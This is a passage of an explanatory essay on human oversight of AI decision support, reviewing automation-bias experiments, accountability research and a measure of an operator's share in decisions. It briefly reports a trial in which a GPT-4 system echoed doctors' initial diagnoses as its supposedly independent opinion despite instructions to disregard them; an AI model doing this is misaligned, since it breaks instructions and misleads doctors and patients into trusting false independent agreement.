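| "Less sensitive" patients: share treated | 56% | 37% |
| "Less sensitive" patients: doctors' rating | 51 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look right. They treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 17 of the others, so roughly 19 patients recovered in the first group and 14 in the second. Among treated patients, the recovery rate was about the same under both labels, but a doctor would have noticed this only if she had thought to compare them.

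This can't explain the second experiment, in which about 21 patients recovered in each group whatever the doctor did. Doctors who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly. They seem to have watched many treated patients recover and credited the drug.

Vinas and colleagues gave the doctors no test results or medical histories, and did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. In a clinic, a doctor could question a label by examining the patient. But outcomes there usually arrive later than they did in the study and have more possible causes, so doctors may learn even less from experience.

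### An AI that stopped working

An operator may also have to notice that a tool she had good reason to trust has become unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied this with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant listened to 40 heart sound recordings, with a picture of the sound on the screen, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

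An AI gave its own verdict on every recording. The researchers told the participants that it had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture and sound also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something was broken.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half had to give an answer and say how confident they were before they saw the verdict, and could then change their answer. The second procedure is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes the operator think a case through.

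Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants accepted its wrong verdict 42% of the time. After the first block they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors. But they did worse than people who judged the same recordings without seeing its verdicts.

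Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Answering before seeing the verdict did not help participants, and it is less certain that it hurt them. In the last block, those who answered first judged 52% of recordings correctly, against 65% for those who saw the verdict first. The two groups diverged significantly over the four blocks, but the gap in the last block was only 13 percentage points. With 24 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven.

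The people who answered first were often right, and their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. They lost accuracy by changing correct answers to agree with the machine. Tiredness or the mismatched pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, since either should have made the first answers less accurate too.

### Self-doubt

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their first answers had dropped by the third block, but trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth.

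Some arithmetic shows how this could happen to a sensible person. Suppose a doctor judges 75% of the recordings correctly, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on 30% of recordings. When its accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree on half. She can notice the increase, but disagreements would also increase if she were the one getting worse. If someone has told her that the AI is 96% accurate, she can reasonably suspect herself.

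The researchers call this account exploratory, and the evidence for it is thin. Over the experiment, average confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and average trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. The account depends on confidence having fallen earlier, in one group of 24.

The AI in this experiment collapsed within 40 recordings. A slower decline, or a tool that was poor from the start, could be harder to spot. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When it was evaluated, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they were badly placed to judge its overall accuracy. A doctor can fairly answer for how she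 handled one alert, but it seems unfair to blame her for missing a failure that shows up only across thousands of cases.

### Why a person and a machine can do worse than the better of the two

In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the people using it 81%, so they would have done better to accept every verdict. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found that this is common. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

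On a yes-or-no question, a person and an AI agree if both are right or both are wrong, and the answer stands. Combining them can therefore gain or lose accuracy only where they disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who had people use an equally accurate AI on different tasks. The first three rows of the table show the measured results, and the rest is a rough calculation that assumes the person and the AI make mistakes independently.

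| Out of 100 cases | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying photographs of birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone is right | 73 | 73 |
| Person alone is right | 55 | 81 |
| Both together are right | 69 | 90 |
| Cases in which exactly one of them is right | 48 | 36 |
| Share of these that people settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Share they would have settled correctly by always siding with the better one | 69% | 61% |

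With the hotel reviews, people were better than chance at deciding whether to trust themselves or the AI, but they would have done better by always trusting the AI. With the birds, they were very good at deciding. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Their averages fit this. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

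This is a problem for decision support, because an organisation has most reason to buy a tool that outperforms its staff. When the tool is better, giving the person the final decision tends to reduce accuracy somewhat. Doing so may still be worthwhile, since the experiments measured task performance and not whether anyone could explain the result to a patient. The losses also came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In tasks such as writing, the person and tool together did slightly better, although that gain could be due to chance.

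Later evidence is mostly similar. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. But their own update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers many more recent experiments, and in it people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations across 171 comparisons. People still did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. There are exceptions, such as *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which people who managed stock with advice from a language model did about 10% better than either people or the model alone.

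So a remedy for wrong advice has to help the operator choose correctly more often between her own judgment and the machine's when they disagree. If it only makes her more suspicious in general, she will reject good advice as well.

### Recording an answer first

The usual argument for having operators answer before they see the system's advice is that people anchor on whatever they see first. A doctor who has already read "abnormal" may listen for an abnormality, and may never form a view of her own that could differ from the system's.

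Earlier results were encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Kunar's students also did better when they searched each mammogram before seeing the red boxes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before judging for themselves, especially when an explanation came first.

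The heart-sound experiment may have gone the other way for several reasons, the most important perhaps being that participants had no easy way to check the advice. A red box on a mammogram marks a place, so a student who overlooked it can go back and examine it. The word "abnormal" beside a heart sound doesn't tell the participant what to listen for. She can replay the recording, but it will sound much as it did before, and she has to decide whether to trust her own hearing or the machine. The researchers had told her that the machine was 96% accurate, which gave her a strong reason to choose the machine.

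Answering first could also wear down a participant's confidence over 40 recordings, because she clearly sees each disagreement with the machine and sees its verdict just before giving her final answer. Nobody has tested this directly. The AI's failure was also far more extreme than in most earlier work. Kunar's boxes were right about most of the cancers, and a procedure that protects people from occasional errors may not work when the machine is wrong every time.

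Recording a first answer has other uses even if it does not improve the final one. Schlicker and colleagues point out that it may keep a doctor's diagnostic skills in practice. It also leaves evidence of what she thought before the machine influenced her, so if she later has to explain why she changed a correct diagnosis, she and the people asking can at least see that she changed it.

### Putting the two opinions side by side

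A system that asks for the operator's first opinion can also compare it with its own and discuss the differences. The idea came partly from a disappointing trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors work through the same cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed, with comments for and against each diagnosis. The doctor could argue with it before giving a final answer. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and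 82% afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either group.

These results are much better than GPT-4 had produced as an ordinary chatbot, but it is hard to say how much the comparison contributed, because both groups had it. The doctors were also more used to AI than those in the earlier trial. Only 8% had never used a language model or similar tool, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Nobody planted errors in the AI's advice, so the nearest evidence on wrong advice comes from doctors revising their first opinions. When they did, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

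As in the heart-sound experiment, answering first gave doctors no overall benefit. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than the doctors who answered first. One possible reason is that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had already been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. This sometimes happened even though the AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers.

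If an AI merely repeats a doctor's opinion and the doctor takes this for independent agreement, the result is worse than having no second opinion. A designer could avoid this fairly easily by having the doctor and the AI each commit to an answer before seeing the other's. This would not have made cognitive forcing work in the heart-sound experiment, though, because the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance.

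### Explanations and their format

An explanation should help when it gives the operator something to check. If the explanation for a diagnosis is that the scan shows fluid around the lung, and the radiologist sees none, she has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting AI advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 real cases from scans and a short description. Some had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step group was clearly more accurate than the group without AI, by 12 percentage points.

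The data give little support to the researchers' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The step-by-step group received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a ranked list, counting only the top entry. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit, although this left out the cases in which the formats differed most.

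The radiologists accepted 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same as for plain wrong diagnoses (25% to 31%). When the first entry in the ranked list was wrong, they adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was further down the same list. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to keep their minds open. Perhaps when someone else has already ranked the list, the alternatives seem to have been weighed already.

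Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. Most of the experiments never told people which answers had been right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both, the pair performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and the true value could be zero or below. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

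The experiments by Vinas and colleagues fit that pattern. Their doctors had plenty of feedback but no explanations, and learned little about the labels. People plausibly need both, because feedback shows that the machine was wrong, and an explanation can show what its mistakes have in common, such as misreading old fractures. But no experiment in the collection varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. Hospitals would also have to arrange the feedback, since a radiologist who refers a patient elsewhere may never learn the diagnosis.

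### Stated uncertainty and nudges

A machine can also display how likely it is to be wrong. The participants in the heart-sound experiment received a general figure, 96%, which may have made things worse by leading them to distrust their own judgment. A general figure also didn't help prevent missed cancers in the mammogram experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson. An operator can use such a figure to decide how much to trust the machine overall, but not to identify which of today's cases to look at again.

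A confidence rating for each case could do that, provided it is lower where the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 100 cases and puts a warning on 20 cases, including 8 of the errors. A case with a warning then has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a case without one has a 2.5% chance, so the doctor can spend her time on the 20. If the warnings fell at random, a case with a warning would be wrong only 10% of the time, and the display would waste her attention. A rating also gives her little warning of an error when the AI is confident in its wrong answer. Ratings that don't reliably identify errors may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from showing the AI's confidence.

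In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version that does not depend on the model's assessment of its own answers. The trial included 72 doctors, all with AI training. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, they worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also received a nudge, meaning a prompt that steers people's attention without restricting their choices. It told them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, it also showed an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

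The doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most direct evidence that any of these remedies works against wrong advice, but the gain is an average over all six cases, so it could come from catching the errors, accepting good advice more readily, or both. The two parts of the nudge were also tested together, so their effects can't be separated. The traffic light seems more likely to have produced the gain, because general accuracy figures have helped little elsewhere.

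The researchers call the light a nudge, but it also gives the doctor new information, because three other models have checked the advice before she sees it. That is probably why it helped. In the trial, people had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, and other models could well disagree with those errors. The other models would be less useful against a mistake that they all make, for example because they were trained on the same outdated guideline. The light would then be green on wrong advice, and the doctor would have even less reason to check it than without the light.

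A warning of this kind also affects how much responsibility a doctor can fairly bear. If the light was red and she accepted the advice without looking at the case again, she can't say she had no reason to doubt it. She has a better excuse than she would have had without the light if it was green and the advice was wrong, and the people who chose the display should then have to explain how they tested it.

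## Does being held to account make operators check the machine?

Rules that keep a person accountable for a machine-supported decision ensure there is someone to ask about it afterwards. They also rest on the prediction that people take more care over decisions they expect to explain. Psychologists have been testing that prediction since the 1980s, and it holds only under some conditions.

### When having to explain oneself improves thinking

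The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to judge the evidence from a murder trial. People usually give too much weight to whatever they learn first. Participants who knew they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, this worked only if they knew before they saw the evidence, presumably because afterwards it was too late to read it more carefully.

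Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguish three ways people cope with having to explain themselves. People who know what their audience thinks, and haven't yet committed themselves, tend to adopt the audience's view, which takes the least effort. People who don't know what the audience thinks try to anticipate objections, so they examine the evidence more critically. People who have already committed themselves look for reasons they were right.

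A claims reviewer might do all three. If her manager chose the scoring software and often praises it, she knows that agreeing with the score will please him. If an outside auditor will question her about some of her files, and she can't guess the auditor's opinion, she has a reason to open the invoice. If the auditor first appears after she has paid the claim, she will probably look for ways to justify the payment.

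*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, leaves them alone or makes them worse. According to Wilkins's summary of the review in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), the benefits were usually greatest when people knew beforehand that they would be accountable and did not know their audience. Wilkins adds that the second condition is unrealistic for most jobs, because employees know their managers.

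Adopting the audience's view may not change what a person believes. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that some people move towards their audience's view, then return to their own once the audience has gone. He also said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Even the helpful kind has a drawback, since Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that accountable people were more easily distracted by details of little relevance. A reviewer trying to be thorough might give weight to an old storm-damage claim that has no bearing on a burst pipe.

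### Answering for the method or for the result

Process accountability requires people to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability holds them responsible only for whether it turned out well. Researchers have mostly preferred process accountability, because pressure for results can make people anxious without giving them any guidance on what to do differently. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

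In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that most of this evidence came from single laboratory sessions. They ran a forecasting tournament in which 1,850 people spent ten months estimating the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. All received the same training. The researchers judged some on accuracy, some on methods and explanations, and some on both equally.

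They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

The averaged forecasts of the group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, compared with 0.297 for the group judged on both accuracy and process and 0.330 for the group judged on process alone (lower is better). If every question had been yes-or-no, these scores would be equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 63%, 61% and 59%, respectively. Outcome accountability therefore led to modestly better forecasts, but the explanations written by forecasters judged on process did more to improve other people's forecasts.

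In a separate comparison, forecasters held accountable for accuracy scored 0.282, against 0.411 for those not held accountable (lower is better). This is limited evidence for accountability in general, because Chang and colleagues say the groups were poorly matched. The unaccountable group also received no feedback, which could explain much of the difference.

The forecasters judged on accuracy received new scores about three times a month, whereas a claims reviewer may never learn that she paid a fraudulent claim. Outcome accountability also rewards right answers rather than checking, so if the software is more accurate than the reviewer, she may get her best record by accepting every score. Process accountability can require her to look at each claim, but if her manager measures this by counting opened files, she could meet the requirement by opening files without examining them.

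### Experiments with automated aids

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability on students in a simulated flight. According to Cummings, the students had to justify their strategies and results, and those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found something similar with 52 students who did a simulated combat identification task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability may also slow people down, and an air-defence crew might not have the extra time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI partner,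 and those who expected to justify their strategy took longer.

Professional pilots responded differently. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so a sincere explanation given afterwards can be wrong about what the person saw.

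The most detailed test is a hiring study, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), which asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to fill two jobs. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, with help from a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover this only by opening the applicants' pages.

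One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors, so it was essential to check all relevant information. A third read that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average for each group | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
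|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they had checked because they felt responsible under the law (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on applicants' chat transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

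People who had read the warning checked more on some measures. Those who had read the notice of responsibility were more likely to say that they had checked because they felt responsible, but their recorded clicks showed no significant increase in checking. The groups were small, so a moderate effect is still possible. For the first job, the notice's plausible effect ranged from about four fewer detail pages to eight more.

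Neither message improved the choices, although people who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly. There was little room for improvement, since every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five. The researchers had also excluded four people who finished unusually fast, who may have been the most inclined to accept the ratings without checking them.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment expect to be evaluated anyway, so telling them they will be held accountable adds little. The same could be true of commercial pilots, who answer for their flying every day. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that accountability may work for the process of deciding but not for its outcome. That explanation fits the evidence badly, because their participants expected questions about their reasoning, while the students in the 2000 experiment made fewer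 errors when they had to answer for their performance.

The content of the message probably matters too. The warning gave people a reason to doubt the ratings, while the notice only told them whose job it was to verify them. Similarly, in Skitka's experiment with crews, a lesson about errors reduced commission errors, but an order to check did not. So accountability seems most likely to increase checking when it is new to the operator and she has some idea of what could be wrong. This reading is tentative because the experiments differ in many other ways.

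### The moral buffer

The pilots' results suggest that an operator's sense that a decision is her own may matter more than a formal statement that she is responsible. Cummings worried that computers weaken this sense. She used the term "moral buffer" for the distance an interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions. This distance can make it easier for people, even those with no bad intentions, to do things they would otherwise find hard to justify to themselves.

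Cummings's main evidence comes from research on violence. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. By her figures, 70% refused when the victim was nearby, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight and out of contact. She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who reported that many people refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost none refused when firing from far away. An officer who redirects a missile on a screen may be more than 1,000 miles from its target.

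These findings support the idea that distance from a victim makes harm easier, but they don't show that a decision-support system has the same effect. A doctor who reads a prognosis at the bedside is as close to her patient as she would be without it. The missile officer would be 1,000 miles away even if he chose the target with a paper map.

Cummings's second argument applies more directly to decision support. People often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. She thought operators might treat the computer as another member of the group and leave part of the responsibility to it. She therefore recommended involving as few people as possible in each decision, but she admitted that researchers knew little about whether people loaf with computers as they do with colleagues.

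### A drone with one option left

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when the machine narrows the operator's choices. In it, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone, each watching ten short flights. When the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, the video stopped after ten seconds and six possible actions appeared. The person then had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

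A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the remaining options always included the right action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

People with one option felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

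That is less encouraging because removing only some of the options did not significantly improve the decisions. Only the people with one option chose significantly better than the others. They also chose faster, unsurprisingly, since they only had to accept the AI's answer. They could reject it, but rejecting it could not save the drone, and they did so in only about 3% of their decisions.

The drone's final crash also shows that the feeling of responsibility is unreliable. Nobody could have prevented the crash, but people with six options felt more responsible for it than people with one because they seemed to have had a choice. A designer could exploit this by adding a second button that no sensible person would press. The operator might then feel responsible for a decision the machine had in effect already made. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, and a company that used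 them would be getting its staff to accept blame they may not deserve.

It is less clear whether people with one option transferred responsibility to the AI. According to the paper's summary, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the paper's results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The participants were also not trained drone operators, and no real drone was at risk.

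The experiment did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less. A survey described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* gives some reason to doubt a simple link. Respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating an autonomous vehicle, but how much they felt in control did not significantly predict whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

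### When agreeing with the machine is easier to defend

Accountability could also make operators check the machine less, if they think they are safest from blame when they follow it. Chang and colleagues describe conformity to standard practice as a prudent political strategy, because a person who conforms can say she did all she could even if the result is bad. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* applies this to public officials, who can say they followed a validated tool whenever they agreed with it.

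Suppose a claims reviewer expects three times as much blame for a mistake she makes by overriding the software as for one she makes by following it. Let *p* be the chance she thinks there is that the software is wrong about a claim. Her expected blame is *p* if she follows it and 3 × (1 − *p*) if she overrides it, so overriding is safer for her only when *p* is above 75%. If she opens the invoice and concludes that the software is 60% likely to be wrong, she still expects less blame for following it. She may then stop opening invoices, since what she finds will rarely change what she does.

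Her employer can create this imbalance without meaning to, for instance by requiring a written reason whenever she overrides a score but not when she accepts one. If an employer instead punishes people mainly for accepting wrong scores, they may start to reject correct ones.

There is little direct evidence that fear of blame makes operators follow wrong advice, but research on managers shows how it could happen. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue that managers who have to justify a decision to others may consider how much those people will value an algorithm's advice. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising professionals took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to emphasise what the people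 they answered to would find acceptable.

Tetlock and colleagues expect people to conform when they know what their audience wants to hear. This may be why accountability worked better in the laboratory than it would in some offices. The students in the flight simulator answered to researchers who wanted accurate decisions and did not care whether anyone agreed with the aid. An office reviewer may answer to the manager who bought the software and promised that it would save time, so she knows what that manager wants to hear.

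Fear of blame can also prevent people from learning from a near miss. Pilots learn from near misses by thinking about what they could have done to reduce the danger. Experiments with novice pilots in simulators and an analysis of incident reports found that pilots did this less when they were accountable to their organisation's supervisors. A reviewer who almost pays a fraudulent claim because of a low score may likewise focus on explaining why the score looked reasonable, and so learn little about when to distrust the next one.

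## How can an operator's real share in decisions be measured?

A claims reviewer who agrees with the software because she has read the invoice leaves almost the same record as one who agrees because it is safer. Their employer, or a claimant who was promised a human decision, may still want to know how much each reviewer contributed. Douer and Meyer proposed a way to calculate this using only the machine's outputs and the operator's choices. Their score runs from 0% to 100% and depends on how well the machine's outputs alone predict the operator's choices.

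### Predicting the operator from the machine

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An event with a probability of 1/8 is as surprising as three heads in a row from a fair coin, so it counts as three bits of surprise. An event with probability *p* has log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise over everything that might happen. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because tails is very surprising but rarely comes up.

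An operator's choices have an entropy too. Suppose software flags 200 of 1,000 insurance claims, and a reviewer decides which claims go to the fraud team. Maria sends 190 of the flagged claims and 8 of the others. Tom, with the same claims and flags, sends 120 of the flagged claims and 60 of the others.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to the fraud team | 198 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 |
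| Uncertainty about each choice, without knowing the flags | 0.72 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Uncertainty about a flagged claim | 0.29 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Uncertainty about an unflagged claim | 0.08 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Average uncertainty, knowing the flags | 0.12 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Reviewer's share | 17% | 74% |

The average in the fifth row gives the unflagged claims four times the weight of the flagged ones because there are four times as many. Knowing the flags leaves only 17% of the original uncertainty about Maria's choices. Tom's choices are much harder to predict.

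Douer and Meyer define the operator's share as H(X|Y) / H(X), where X is the operator's choice, Y is the machine's output, H is entropy, and the vertical bar means "given". The numerator equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the entropy of both together minus the entropy of the machine's output. This version is best taken from the 2018 paper, since Douer and Meyer misprinted it as H(X,Y) − H(X) when they reported their experiments in 2019.

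### Coin-tossers and experts who agree

The score measures how independent an operator's decisions are from the software's flags. It doesn't measure how good those decisions are, so Tom's 74% does not make him a better reviewer than Maria. If he tossed a coin for every claim, he would score 100%, because the flags don't help predict a coin toss. If he always did the opposite of what the software suggested, he would score 0% despite disagreeing every time, because his decisions could be predicted perfectly from the flags.

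The score can also underrate a good operator. Suppose Maria reads every file before she looks at the flag, and both she and the software are nearly always right. Their answers will nearly always match, so her score will be close to zero, even though she would have made the same decisions without the software. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the operator's *unique* contribution, and Maria adds little that the software doesn't also supply. A low score therefore can't prove that someone is rubber-stamping. To establish that, the employer needs a record of the operator's judgment before she saw the flag. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer's first judgment differs from the machine's.

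The general version of the formula uses the action that a person or machine finally carries out as X, which is the better choice for accountability. At the insurance company described earlier, a reviewer's mark had no effect on payment whenever the fraud score was above 80. Her marks on those claims could be highly independent of the software, but the payments followed it completely. The general version would therefore give her a share of zero in those claims.

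This kind of calculation suits a yes-or-no decision, but an operator may also sign a text that a machine drafted. For such texts, *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a related ratio: the information that the person's input shares with the finished text, divided by all the information in the text. By this measure, a police officer who gave the software a short prompt would have a small share in the report, even if she then checked every sentence against the footage. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI in mathematical research, warns that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning until someone specifies what it measures. "The officer contributed 10%" could refer to words, hours or ideas, and none of these would show whether she can vouch for the facts.

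### Students inspecting rectangles

The formula can also give the ideal share, which a perfectly rational operator would have if she knew how accurate she and the machine were. Douer and Meyer tested how close real people come to it. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and the defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be longer. A red or green square showed the machine's classification. Students gained a point for a right answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They judged 100 items with each of two machines, the first 50 as practice.

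The researchers controlled the difficulty of the task by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. For half of the students, even a perfect judge of the rectangles would have been right only 69% of the time. For the other half, the limit was 87%. One machine was right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The last two columns of the table convert Douer and Meyer's measure of sensitivity into the accuracy of a judge with no bias towards either answer.

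| Best possible accuracy from the rectangle alone | Machine's accuracy | Ideal share | Actual share | Best possible accuracy together | Actual accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 87% | 84% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 93% | 90% |

The students' share was fairly close to the ideal except when the task was hard and the machine was good. Those students should have left nearly everything to the machine, but their actual share was 46%. With the machine they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the machine alone had 2.3. They made about three more mistakes per 100 items than they would have made by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. In a second experiment, 30 other students did the same, with a share of 43%.

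Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. That is plausible, but the students did notice that one machine was better than the other, and 50 practice items may have been too few to learn how much better. The task was also far simpler than most jobs, and the students found out after every item whether they had been right.

Students also rated how much they had contributed. Their ratings rose and fell with their measured share, but depended more on how good they thought the machine was. Asking operators about their contribution is easy, but their answers will partly reflect their opinion of the tool.

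### When more human involvement means more mistakes

These results suggest that giving people a real say can lead to more mistakes. If a regulator required operators to have a share of at least 40%, the students with the hard task and the good machine would have met the requirement, but they would have made fewer mistakes with a share below it. Douer and Meyer calculated that the ideal share shrinks as the machine improves, falling below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person and nearly to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. In the pooled experiments on people working with AI described earlier, the pair also tended to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better than the person.

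In at least one real job, the operator's ideal share in decisions is exactly zero. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory where a sensor reports that a milk container is empty and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly reports a full container as empty. But there are about 3,900 alerts a month, so 99.97% of them are right. The operators estimated that their own memory of which containers were full was right about 90% of the time.

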